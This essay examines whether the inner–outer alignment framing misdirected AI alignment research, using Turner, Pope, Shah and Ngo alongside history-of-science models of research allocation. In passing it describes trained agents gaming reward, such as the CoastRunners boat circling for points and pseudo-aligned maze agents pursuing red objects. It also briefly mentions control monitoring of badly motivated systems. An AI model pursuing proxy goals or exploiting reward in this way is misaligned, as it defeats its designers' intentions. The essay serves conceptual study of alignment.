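# How to judge whether the inner–outer alignment distinction misdirected alignment research

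## The inner–outer distinction and the charges against it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divided the problem into two parts, and many researchers have since adopted the division. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to adopt that objective. Within a year, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) used outer and inner alignment as two of its four criteria for comparing safety plans. The syllabus for *Week 2* of an MIT course on AI alignment covers outer alignment and the ways it fails.

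Alignment researchers have made several different complaints about the inner–outer distinction. Alex Turner (2022) stated his in the title of his essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Quintin Pope, whose ideas contributed to that essay, said that the field had ruled out the kinds of approach that might contain a solution. Rohin Shah thought that people who sort failures into "outer" and "inner" are often confused. Evidence for one of these complaints need not support the others. To judge any of them, a reader needs to know roughly what happens when a system learns.

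### How training adjusts a model

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, loosely describes training as a search for a computer program that does the task well, after which the searchers usually know very little about how the program works inside.

The search needs a score. Suppose a programmer feeds a photograph of a cat into a network, and the network assigns the label "cat" a probability of 0.2. A loss function turns that answer into a number, which is high here because the probability should have been near 1. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The list of slopes is the gradient, and the training program moves all the parameters a short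 way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient of the loss)

Training repeats this over a great many examples.

In reinforcement learning the system acts, for instance by moving through a maze, and a program or a person scores what it did. The score is the reward, and higher is better. In one of the simplest methods, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, each update has this form:

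change in parameters = step size × reward × (direction that makes the actions just taken more likely)

A large reward strongly pushes the network towards repeating those actions, and a negative reward pushes it away from them. The reward only multiplies the size of the change. In the basic setup, the network does not receive the reward as an input, and it runs without a reward once training stops.

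Neither formula determines what the trained network will do in situations that training didn't cover. Two networks can earn identical scores throughout training and behave differently afterwards, and the inner–outer distinction began as a way to talk about that possibility.

### The definitions of 2019 and 2021

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer did any searching. The training procedure is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through parameter settings, and Hubinger and colleagues call its criterion the base objective. The trained network is usually not an optimizer, but it could be one if training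 happened to produce a network that runs its own planning algorithm. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective it plans by is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that gave good results in the training environment, and no programmer writes it down.

Outer alignment, in the 2019 sense, is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

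"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would therefore have given exactly the same rewards throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the blue doors, or it may navigate just as skillfully to the red objects. The paper calls an agent that does the latter pseudo-aligned. If the programmers wanted an agent that finds the way out of a building, and some of the doors open onto cupboards, there is also an outer problem, because "reach a door" was the wrong thing to reward.

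The 2019 definition of inner alignment applies only if the agent plans by an objective, a condition people often drop. An agent that had only learned a habit of turning towards red patches would fail just as badly in the blue-door maze, but it would have no mesa-objective to compare with anything. Hubinger and colleagues add that designers might not need to solve inner alignment if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. Hubinger kept the condition in a later clarification, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. There he called the broader failure, in which a system's abilities carry over to new circumstances but its objective does not, a failure of "objective robustness", and treated inner alignment as one subproblem of objective robustness. He also kept the condition on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he introduced the 2019 paper as a study of trained models that themselves carry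 out a search, and only then distinguished the loss function used in training from the objective that such a model learns to follow internally.

In 2021 Hubinger restated both terms, in wording that Turner quotes, as parts of a "training story", an account of what a developer expects training to produce. A training story includes a training goal, which describes the model the developer hopes to get, and a training rationale, the reasons for expecting that model and not another. Outer alignment became the problem of finding a loss or reward function such that a model optimizing for it would be desirable. Inner alignment became the problem of constructing a training rationale that results in a model that optimizes for that function.

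In the maze example, the revised definition of outer alignment has a designer consider whether an agent devoted to reaching doors would be good to have. Under the revised definition of inner alignment, the designer looks for a reason to expect this training to produce that agent. Training with only red doors gives no such reason, but varying the colours would. The 2021 terms thus describe steps in a plan, whereas the 2019 terms compare objectives, one of which is inside a finished system.

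Recasting the terms this way led Hubinger to what he called "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology". The terms rest on the assumption that a developer should first find an aligned loss function and then try to train a model that aims to optimize it. A designer might instead get a door-seeking agent by rewarding it for turning the right corners early on, using a reward that nobody would want an agent to maximize. If that worked, the plan would succeed without outer or inner alignment. So one of the distinction's originators had conceded a central point of Turner's essay before Turner published it, and Turner cites the remark.

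### Turner's objections

Turner's essay criticizes a plan with three steps: write a loss function that captures what people want very closely, train a system on it, and get the system to care only about optimizing it. He takes the outline from an interview with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, but says he doesn't know whether it is Christiano's favourite plan. He objects to each step for different reasons.

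Turner uses "robust grading" to mean scoring that stays accurate however hard a capable system works to raise the score. His objection to the loss function itself is that robust grading is both very hard to achieve and unnecessary. He considers an agent that chooses plans by how many diamonds an extremely smart judge would expect from them. The agent's decisions depend on the judge's estimate, so it pursues diamonds only as long as nothing else raises the estimate as far, and a capable planner will look for something else. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective has inputs that score high for reasons unrelated to what the designers meant to measure. In an appendix, he argues more generally against literal robust grading, because any scoring procedure has to run on a physical device, and a system able to act on the world can always raise the score by altering the device's output. He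 would rather aim for an agent whose decisions depend on diamonds instead of a judge's estimate.

Turner also notes that researchers have found no objective that is safe to maximize, even for modest tasks such as duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing further. He grants that at first sight these failures suggest that alignment is hard. They suggest a bad frame instead only if one accepts his view of training. Both explanations predict the same failures, so the failures are not evidence for one over the other.

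Two replies propose a much weaker requirement than robustness against any possible optimizer. Commenting on a draft, Christiano said that the reward only has to track value in the situations the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two differ. A commenter on *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, a forum post about the terms, argued similarly that a reward process has to hold up only against the particular system in training, with its actual abilities, and that overseers might use that system's own knowledge to help them grade it. Neither reply shows whether even this weaker requirement can be met with a very capable system.

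Turner's best-known objection is to the training step. He says loss and reward shape the circuits inside a network as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel does not have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, though the trainer does not value lifted paws in themselves. Designers who insist that the reward must express the final goal rule out methods like this. The REINFORCE formula above supports his account of the mechanics, since the reward there only scales an adjustment. Richard Ngo, whom Turner quotes, had already written that the objective function is a powerful tool because samples from it shape an agent's motivations, and that it does not define them.

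Shah compared describing training as "optimizing the network to get reward" to Newtonian mechanics, and describing it as a sequence of parameter updates to quantum mechanics. The second description is more accurate but harder to reason with. On this view, the first is a reasonable shortcut for anyone who remembers where it fails. Turner agrees that it works well for chess, where a program can check the win condition exactly.

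The chisel view gives no way to tell which rewards produce which motives, and Turner calls that the bottleneck problem in alignment. One reviewer of his essay fully accepted the chisel view but drew the opposite lesson, that designers have even less control over the result than they had supposed. Turner said he would grow more pessimistic about the approach if, within about a year, it had not yielded empirically verified insights that would not have happened without it.

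Turner argues against the last step of the plan by using humans as an example. The brain contains reward circuitry, but people generally do not end up devoted to its output. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximizing reward. Past rewards helped build his attachment to his friends, and that attachment now motivates him directly. Turner also cites the medical case of a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an implanted electrode and neglected her family and health to do it. He says this is roughly what optimizing the human reward system looks like, and that it is fortunate people mostly do not do so. He concludes that human values arose as inner alignment failures with respect to the brain's reward system, and that anyone who aims at exact inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced human-compatible values. He also thinks exact alignment is unnecessary,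 because an agent can have many values and concern for people will still influence its decisions as long as that concern is strong.

The obvious objection is that engineers need not copy nature, since they did not build aeroplanes with flapping wings. Turner replies in an imagined dialogue that we would be more likely to find inner alignment in humans if it were a natural way to instil values than if values came about by other routes. This is fair reasoning. He estimates that its absence in humans is worth "around a bit or so" of evidence, which in information theory means roughly a doubling of the odds, but the essay's rhetoric is much stronger than that.

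Turner qualifies his criticism in other ways too. He writes that research would gain enormously from dropping "certain ways of outer/inner-centric thinking for most situations", but he allows that those ways of thinking have some uses, and says he appreciates and respects the work that many smart people have done through them. He also objects to some versions of the distinction less than others. Hubinger privately gave him an account in which the aim is simply a model with the goal that the reward function describes. For example, a designer rewards an agent for getting gold coins and hopes for an agent that wants gold coins. The reward process can be foolable, say by a faked video of a coin, without wrecking this plan in principle, because nobody is asking the agent to maximize the output of that process. Turner disagreed with this account much less. He thought it might even fit shard theory,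 the account he favours, in which values are many separate influences on decisions, each active in its own contexts and built up by past reinforcement. He rejects the version that demands a reward that would be safe for a superhuman system to maximize.

### Pope's walled-off region and Shah's sorting problem

Pope's charge differs from the others because it is about the history of the field. In a passage that Turner reproduces, he describes "few-cruxed problems", on which a handful of wrong background assumptions can block nearly all progress. His example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of alien civilizations. Pope says people kept proposing ingenious mechanisms to explain the silence, when the mistake was in how they calculated the expected number of civilizations. He names two such assumptions in alignment, that human values form by a complex process and that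 designers should try to avoid inner alignment failures. If human values are themselves the product of an inner alignment failure, he argues, researchers should by default have studied which failures produce which values, and then tried to bring about one that produces good values. What they did instead, he writes, was "almost completely wall off that entire search space of possible solutions".

This is the most serious of the accusations and the hardest to check. The wall did damage only if a solution lies behind it, and Pope allows that exploration might show the approach to be impossible. He also holds that on few-cruxed problems, the effort people have already spent is almost no evidence of how much work remains once they correct their assumptions. He would therefore expect a lack of progress before the correction, but so would someone who thinks the problem is just very hard. His claim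 about what the field did is easier to check, since one can look at what alignment researchers worked on and what they declined to work on.

About a month after Turner's essay, Shah raised an objection that doesn't depend on any view about where the solution lies. He thinks it is misguided to classify failures as outer or inner. To see why, consider a variant of the maze in which a person watches the agent on a screen and presses a reward button each time it reaches a door, always correctly. Later, with nobody there to press the button, the agent runs to a red poster in a new maze. If the reward function was "a door, as judged by a careful observer", the agent has failed to pursue it, and the failure is inner. If the reward function was "whatever makes this observer press the button", and the observer would have mistaken the poster for a door, the agent has done what would have been rewarded,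 and the failure is outer. The classification therefore depends on a guess about a reward that nobody gave, and that reward cannot have influenced the agent.

One can instead look only at the feedback actually given in training, and call a failure outer if that feedback was bad. This requires a definition of bad feedback. It might be enough for feedback to reward the right action, or the action might also have to be done for the right reasons. The same failure can be inner under the first definition and outer under the second. Asking for the root cause does not help much when several causes contributed. Shah reported that working alignment researchers gave inconsistent answers to a quiz he gave them. He does think some cases are clear. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle for points without finishing the race, which he counts as a case of faulty reward, and in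 the platform game CoinRun, an agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

None of this shows that the distinction leads people towards an impossible plan, as Turner claims, or that it hid the right one, as Pope claims. Categories can be confusing to apply without doing the field much harm beyond some muddled arguments.

### The replies in defence

One reply comes from Shah himself, who says outer and inner alignment are best thought of as one way to structure a plan. The plan is to decide what good feedback is, build a process that gives it, then look for new situations in which the system would act badly and correct for them. In the interview, Christiano likewise used the words mostly for a particular two-step strategy, and he did not think anyone could point to the outer and inner parts of a system. A person who treats the terms this way can set them aside when a different plan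 looks better. Shah would go further and avoid the terms altogether, talking more plainly about the quality of feedback and the distribution of training data.

The commenter on *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* defends the pair on other grounds, as names for two threats. The outer threat is that problematic rewards lead to catastrophe. The inner threat is that the system pursues an undesirable objective and causes catastrophe even though the rewards were fine. These threats need not have matching solutions. For example, AI control researchers address the inner threat without attempting inner alignment, by designing restrictions and monitoring meant to keep even a badly motivated system from doing great harm. The commenter separates this sense of the terms from a second one, in which "outer" and "inner" name two conditions that a specific type of safety proposal has to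 meet, and suggests that much of the confusion comes from mixing the two senses.

Richard Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, defends the distinction while admitting that it is hard to pin down. He first defines the two failures by behaviour. When a competent system misbehaves in a new environment, the failure is outer if the behaviour would still score high on the original reward and inner if it would score low. This works when the new environment resembles the old one, but when it differs greatly there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward to it, which is the difficulty Shah raises. Ngo therefore defines the failures by their causes instead. A failure is outer if changing a few training rewards would have prevented the misbehaviour, and inner if the system leaned so strongly towards it that hardly any change of rewards would have helped. This makes the distinction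 a matter of degree, which Ngo accepts. He encourages researchers to switch between versions depending on what they are working on.

These replies answer Turner quite well but Pope less well. Someone who uses the terms for threats, or for one plan among several, is not committed to robust grading, so Turner's charge does not apply to them. Pope's charge is about what researchers did. If enough of them read "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" as two jobs to finish, the existence of a more careful reading would not undo the effect. The division is easy to read that way because it seems to let two groups each take half the problem and then join their results.

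### A neighbouring charge about reward

The largest estimate of the time lost to early conceptual errors comes from a later memo by Turner, published in 2024. He wrote that deep errors in foundational alignment texts had wasted tens of thousands of researcher-hours, including thousands of his own, but he does not show how he arrived at the number. His example is a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the figure is not an estimate of the time lost to the inner–outer distinction. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and he judged the method unpromising for that reason. Turner answers that reward controls the strength of parameter updates, that nothing in the update equations makes a trained system seek reward, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback went on to become one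 of the best tools for making language models behave.

The belief that trained systems seek reward differs from the inner–outer distinction and in one respect conflicts with it. Hubinger and colleagues separated the mesa-objective from the base objective because a trained system might not pursue what it was rewarded for. Someone who assumed that systems seek their reward would see no inner alignment problem. The two ideas overlap in the search for a reward that would be safe to maximize, which is what one would want if systems were going to maximize it. Both ideas may therefore account for some of the hours Turner lost, but the memo gives no way to divide those hours between them.

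Critics of the memo also disputed its premise, pointing out that some reinforcement-learning methods do search for high reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible continuations. Given enough search, errors in the network's estimates stop mattering and the program's choices converge on whatever wins, including giving up pieces to make a lead safer. Turner replied that searching with a learned evaluator is not the same as directly optimizing the reward signal, and his critics answered that the evaluator only stores results from such a search. Another participant thought the early writers' view was reasonable given the planning systems prominent in the mid-2010s, but conceded that it turned out wrong for language models, whose developers mostly use relatives of REINFORCE. Bostrom's passage describes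 systems that learn to evaluate states and actions, which are closer to AlphaZero than to REINFORCE. Where the early writers were wrong, then, they had applied a claim about one family of algorithms to another, and the time researchers lost to that error is weak evidence of how much the inner–outer distinction set them back.

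## What the charge claims, and compared with what

Anyone who says that the inner–outer distinction misdirected alignment research is making a claim about causes, and the claim has five links:

1. Researchers adopted the framework, meaning a shared set of concepts that tells them what the problems are and what would count as solving them.
2. Adopting it changed what they believed or what they chose to do.
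3. Effort therefore moved from some lines of research to others.
4. A better use of that effort was available at the time.
5. The field made less progress as a result.

The charge fails if any one of these is missing, and each needs its own evidence. Adoption is the easiest to document, since syllabuses and citations can show that people used the words "outer" and "inner". But a researcher who already meant to study faulty reward functions could have continued the same project and called it outer alignment. Wide use also doesn't show that the terms were good. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that scientists who share problems, data and methods become less independent of one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. To show that the distinction changed anyone's choices, a critic would need more specific evidence, such as a researcher's account of dropping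 a project because it belonged to neither half of the problem, or a shift in research topics after 2019 that was larger among people who used the terms.

Whether researchers could have put their effort to better use depends on the knowledge and machines they had. The update formula behind Turner's chisel argument dates from 1992, so anyone in 2019 could have reasoned from it. But researchers in 2019 could hardly have run experiments on how feedback shapes the motives of a capable language model, because such models barely existed. Even if researchers did neglect something better, the field may have lost little, for instance if a few people outside the main group did the neglected work anyway.

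Shah complains that researchers sort the same failures differently. This is a claim about what they believe, and he could be right even if nobody changed a project because of it. Pope's complaint about the walled-off region depends on all five links.

Whether a framework is true and whether it did harm are separate questions. Suppose trained networks never plan by an objective of their own, so mesa-optimizers do not exist. Researchers who believed in mesa-optimizers might still have built mazes in which the red doors turn blue, and their findings about how trained behaviour carries over to new situations would be useful.

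Harm can also occur without any false belief, though this is less obvious. Kitcher (1990) gives a simple case in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. Some chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees, correctly, that any one chemist has better odds with crystallography, so everyone uses it. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, and the chemists "are still working on the problem". The community did badly because it tried only one method, even though each chemist judged the odds well.

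### Four baselines

Harm, then, is a difference between two courses of research:

harm = progress on the baseline − progress actually made

The baseline is the alternative course of research that a critic compares with the actual one. A positive result means the framework set the field back relative to that baseline, and a negative result means it helped. The comparison also needs a measure of progress, such as the chance that the field finds a workable approach to alignment by some date.

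The simplest comparison is with a field that never divided the problem. Shah's advice to avoid the terms and talk about feedback and training data suggests such a baseline. But leaving the problem undivided would not have given researchers a clear view of the whole. They would still have needed some way to choose projects, and without a shared one they might have spread their work across many small projects.

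Pope says what researchers should have studied instead, so his complaint should be judged by comparing the inner–outer distinction with a rival framework. The comparison is fair only if researchers could have adopted that rival at the time. Turner published his case for the chisel view in 2022, so a comparison that assumes the whole field held that view in 2019 would credit researchers with ideas he published three years later.

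A critic can also accept the framework and object only to its popularity. The baseline is then the same framework with fewer adherents. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which concerns AI research in general, grants that concentration can be efficient but argues that a dominant paradigm removes the variety from which a successor has to come. The paper presents its simulation, which uses hand-tuned settings, as an illustration rather than a prediction. This kind of harm could go unnoticed for years, until the field needed an alternative and nobody knew how to pursue one.

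Finally, the same framework might have arrived later. If "Risks from Learned Optimization" had appeared in 2023 instead of 2019, its terms might have fitted large language models better, because researchers could have tried them on real ones. But researchers would also have had four fewer years to look for the failures it described. It isn't clear which effect would have been larger.

### If others would have drawn the same distinction

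Comparison with a history in which a framework arrived later matters most for judging the people who introduced it. If another group would have drawn the inner–outer distinction within a year, then Hubinger and colleagues made about a year's difference. The framework might still have helped or harmed the field a great deal compared with having no such distinction.

Arguments of this sort go back at least to 1828, when the historian Thomas Macaulay remarked that "without Copernicus we should have been Copernicans" (quoted in Radick, 2016, *Presidential address*). The usual evidence is that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. In the spring of 1900, three botanists separately published the patterns of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had found in peas in the 1860s. The anthropologist Alfred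 Kroeber later claimed that if those three had missed the patterns, six others would have announced them within a year.

Kroeber's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one he made. Three rediscoveries in one season are good reason to think that somebody would soon have noticed the ratios in the peas, but much weaker reason to think that biologists would have built their whole science of heredity around those ratios. Radick describes an English biologist, W. F. R. Weldon, who wanted to build it around variation, ancestry and environment instead. Weldon died in 1906 with his book on it unfinished.

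The historian Peter Bowler thinks that biology without *On the Origin of Species* would have ended up with roughly the same elements but in a different order, and that the order affects which ideas people treat as central or marginal. Radick adopts this middle position for genetics.

The same division applies to alignment. Someone would quite likely have noticed before long that a trained system can pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded, because systems do this and people watch them. It is less certain that researchers would then have treated this as one half of the alignment problem, with the choice of objective as the other half. Turner and Pope object mostly to this second step. Evidence of replacement would therefore have to show that other people independently divided the problem in the same way, not just that they noticed the same failure.

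### Could the science have gone otherwise?

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the 1990s disputes over whether science is socially constructed involved a serious underlying question: whether a science could have developed quite differently and been just as successful. Some people say no, because they think successful inquiry would inevitably reach much the same results. Others think the results are contingent, and they expect historical accidents to explain part of what scientists now believe.

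James Cushing's *Quantum Mechanics* (1994) is one of the most detailed arguments for contingency. In the standard Copenhagen interpretation, a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. The two predict the same experimental results for ordinary quantum mechanics, so physicists could not have chosen between them by experiment. Cushing argued that Bohm's version could have become the standard one if accidents of history had been different.

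If Cushing is right, physicists could have had another framework, but they wouldn't necessarily have done better with it. A Bohmian physics would have made the same predictions, so any gain would have had to come from the new ideas it led to. Similarly, showing that alignment researchers could easily have thought in other terms would establish that the distinction was contingent, but not that it misdirected their research.

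Some historians distrust counterfactual history. Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, argued in *Altered Pasts* (2014) that it is mostly wishful fantasy. His worry is partly justified here, since a researcher whose favourite approach the field ignored has a motive to imagine a past in which that approach succeeded. Radick replies that historians cannot explain anything without counterfactuals, because saying that something mattered means saying that things would have gone differently without it. He quotes Evans's own claim that Nazi ideology could not have developed as it did without the language of Social Darwinism.

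I think Radick's reply succeeds against a general ban.

It doesn't support any particular counterfactual, though, and Radick admits that nobody can explain well why some counterfactuals convince people and others don't. He has tried to gather evidence by teaching students a version of Weldon's genetics.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed criteria for a sound counterfactual in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A critic might claim that if nobody had published the inner–outer distinction in 2019, alignment researchers would have learned how to instil chosen values in a system by 2022. Tetlock and Belkin first require clarity about what changes and what follows, so the critic has to say what "learned how" means. The steps from the change to the result must also be explicit and consistent with each other. It would be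 inconsistent to suppose that without the distinction researchers would have worried less about what goals trained systems acquire but worked harder to find out.

Another of their criteria is that the imagined past should change as few known facts as possible. Removing one paper changes far less than converting the whole field to Turner's view in 2019. The steps must also agree with well-established theory and statistical regularities, such as how often a small field solves a hard problem in three years.

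Their last criterion is the most useful for alignment because it doesn't depend on knowing how a different past would have gone. It requires that the principles connecting the change to its result have consequences that someone can check elsewhere. If the distinction held people back, groups that ignored it should have made faster progress than groups that used it, other things being equal.

### A worked example with invented numbers

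Kitcher built a simple model of how a scientific community should divide its effort, and the model shows how much depends on the baseline. In one version, the chance that an approach succeeds when n researchers work on it is

m(1 − e^(−kn))

Here m is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k sets how quickly extra people help. The first few researchers add the most, and later ones add less and less. For a community of N researchers and two approaches with the same k, the best number to put on the first approach is

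n = (kN + ln m₁ − ln m₂) / 2k

If both approaches are equally promising, half the community should work on each. If one is more promising, more people should work on it, but everyone should work on it only if it is far more promising. With 100 researchers and k = 0.03, it would have to be about 20 times as promising. Kitcher therefore thinks geologists were better off because a few of them, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the physical arguments against it looked very strong.

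Suppose a framework leads 90 of 100 researchers to approach A, while the other 10 work on approach B. Without the framework, the 90 might have pursued a third approach, C. In this example, k is 0.03, and m is 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. All the numbers are invented.

With 90 people, A succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 − e^(−2.7)), or about 0.28. With 10 people, B succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.3)), or about 0.13. If the two outcomes are independent, both approaches fail with probability 0.72 × 0.87, or about 0.63, which leaves a 37% chance that at least one succeeds. The same calculation for other divisions of the 100 researchers gives:

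| Division of effort | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90 on A, 10 on B (actual) | 37% |
| 30 on A, 70 on B | 54% |
| 50 on A, 50 on B | 53% |
| 100 on B | 48% |
| 90 on C, 10 on B | 21% |

The framework lowered the field's chance of success by 17 percentage points compared with the 30–70 split, but raised it by 16 compared with a field in which the 90 worked on C. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about what happened and still disagree about whether the framework did harm, because they had different baselines in mind. Kitcher assumes, to simplify the algebra, that two methods cannot both succeed. On that assumption the loss becomes 21 points and the gain 19, so the conclusion is the same.

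The even split, which is the baseline with fewer adherents, does almost as well as the 30–70 split, so most of the loss came from crowding. The ninetieth researcher on A adds less than a tenth of a point to A's chance of success, whereas an eleventh researcher on B would add about one point to B's. The table also shows that a true belief can do harm. B is the best approach, but if all 100 researchers had worked on it for that reason, their chance of success would have been lower than with either the 30–70 split or the even one.

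The result also depends on how promising B is, and critics and defenders of the inner–outer distinction disagree about that. If m for B were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the actual division would give a 29% chance of success and the 30–70 split 21%. The framework would then have helped relative to the same baseline that made it look harmful. Pope's charge therefore depends heavily on whether a solution lies in the region he says researchers walled off.

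Kitcher also considered researchers who care only about winning a prize, assuming that everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to win it. In the example, with 90 people on A and 10 on B, each person on A has about a 0.3% chance of the prize, while anyone who moved to B would have about a 1.3% chance. If researchers knew these odds, they would keep moving until roughly 72 were on B and 28 on A, which is close to the best division for the community.

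So a critic has to explain why researchers stayed with A. Perhaps the framework made B's prospects hard to see, which is close to what Pope alleges. Perhaps other researchers gave credit only for work on A, or perhaps B was never as good as the critic thinks. Another possibility comes from Kitcher's second version of the model, in which an approach makes little progress until a critical mass of people has joined it. One person who leaves A for B then gains nothing, and the community can stay stuck until the head of a laboratory moves a whole group at once.

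Critical mass also strengthens the case for some shared framework. Suppose that ten approaches each have a 30% chance of success with 50 people, and that progress follows Kitcher's second curve. If 100 researchers spread themselves evenly over all ten, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is about 27%. If they split evenly between any two, it is 51%. A framework that concentrated researchers in this way would have nearly doubled this field's chance of success, even if it had picked the two approaches at random.

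### When close communication settles a question too early

Kitcher assumes that researchers know the odds, which real researchers have to learn, partly from each other. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman asks whether sharing more always helps them learn better. He imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one they already understand well. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

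Suppose the new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it get mildly discouraging results by bad luck. If all four researchers share their results, even the most optimistic one's confidence that the new treatment is better drops to 0.46. Nobody tries it again, and since work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, nobody discovers the mistake. In Zollman's example this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have stayed above one half and she would have tried the new treatment again.

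Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, every researcher saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups reached agreement faster, but they agreed on the worse option more often.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the effect usually disappears. In Zollman's original setup, the two options succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, so they are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the connected group found the better option 99.12%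 of the time, after 20 rounds on average, while the ring always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

Less communication helps only when a community is small, has little data and is choosing between nearly equal options. Alignment research around 2020 arguably met the first two conditions, and its rival approaches were hard to rank. It is therefore worth checking whether the field settled too early, but Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which of these models. The fit with alignment is also loose because the researchers in Zollman's model pass on misleading results, whereas people who adopt a framework pass on a way of posing questions, and because researchers can learn about one alignment approach by working on another.

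In all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a community does need some diversity of belief for a while. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that this diversity can come from limited information or from researchers who start with extreme beliefs, but that with both at once the community never reaches agreement. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather get it from stubborn or exploratory researchers, or from higher standards of evidence, than from withholding data. On this account, the field could benefit from a few people like Turner and Pope even if they turned out to be wrong.

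Zollman's historical example, research on stomach ulcers, has become a standard story of a misdirected field. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method could not detect the kind that causes ulcers. According to the usual account, his study persuaded researchers to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and the field lost about three decades before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori* in the 1980s. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) still uses the case to illustrate why research communities should pursue several approaches at once.

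Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked the story by analysing English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study, and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work, and many doctors had turned to stress and personality as causes. The field did lose years by neglecting the right answer, but Palmer's paper cannot have caused that neglect, which had begun before the paper was published.

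Pope's charge can be checked in the same way. If hardly anyone before 2019 was studying which alignment failures produce good values, the inner–outer distinction may have helped keep people from taking up that question, but it did not cause them to abandon it.

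## Experiments and natural experiments on frameworks

Publication records can show when researchers gave up an idea, as in the case of ulcers and bacteria, but not what the same people would have thought under a different framework. Researchers can get closer to that by teaching different frameworks to different groups and comparing them. They can also look for an event that disturbed some fields and left similar ones alone, such as the early death of a leading scientist. Both methods have been tried in other sciences, and the results suggest how someone could test the inner–outer distinction.

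### Weldon's objections to Mendelism

Mendel sorted his peas into pairs of types, such as yellow or green and round or wrinkled. His followers explained each pair by hereditary factors, later called genes. An offspring gets one factor from each parent, and a "dominant" factor hides a "recessive" one. Weldon collected peas from commercial breeders in Britain and France, and in 1902 he published a photograph showing them in every shade from deep green to deep yellow. He accepted that Mendel's ratios could occur. But Mendel had obtained them by choosing varieties with clean differences and excluding the rest, and Weldon thought other choices would have given other patterns. He even believed a breeder could establish a race of peas in which green was dominant over yellow.

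In Radick's reconstruction, Weldon thought simple categories hid variation that might hold clues to how inheritance works. He thought they also encouraged people to ignore ancestry, even though two identical green peas with different ancestors might breed differently. Above all, he held that a factor's effect depends on its surroundings, inside and outside the organism, so every trait is both inherited and acquired. He died in 1906, at 46, after a short illness. His chief opponent, William Bateson of Cambridge, went on to lead the new science and named it "genetics".

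Radick (2024), in *Alternative Paths for Genetics, Then and Now*, calls Mendelism's success something of a historical accident. His alternative history is fairly modest. He expects that biologists would still have done the classic breeding experiments on fruit flies and would have found the structure of DNA in much the same way, because that discovery relied on X-ray crystallography and chemistry and owed little to Mendel's ratios. But he thinks researchers would have routinely varied the environment as well as the genes, and that simplistic Mendelian claims about complex human traits, which people used to justify harsh eugenic policies in 1920s America and Nazi Germany, would have carried less authority. On this account, someone who measured progress only by molecular discoveries would find that Mendelism did almost no harm.

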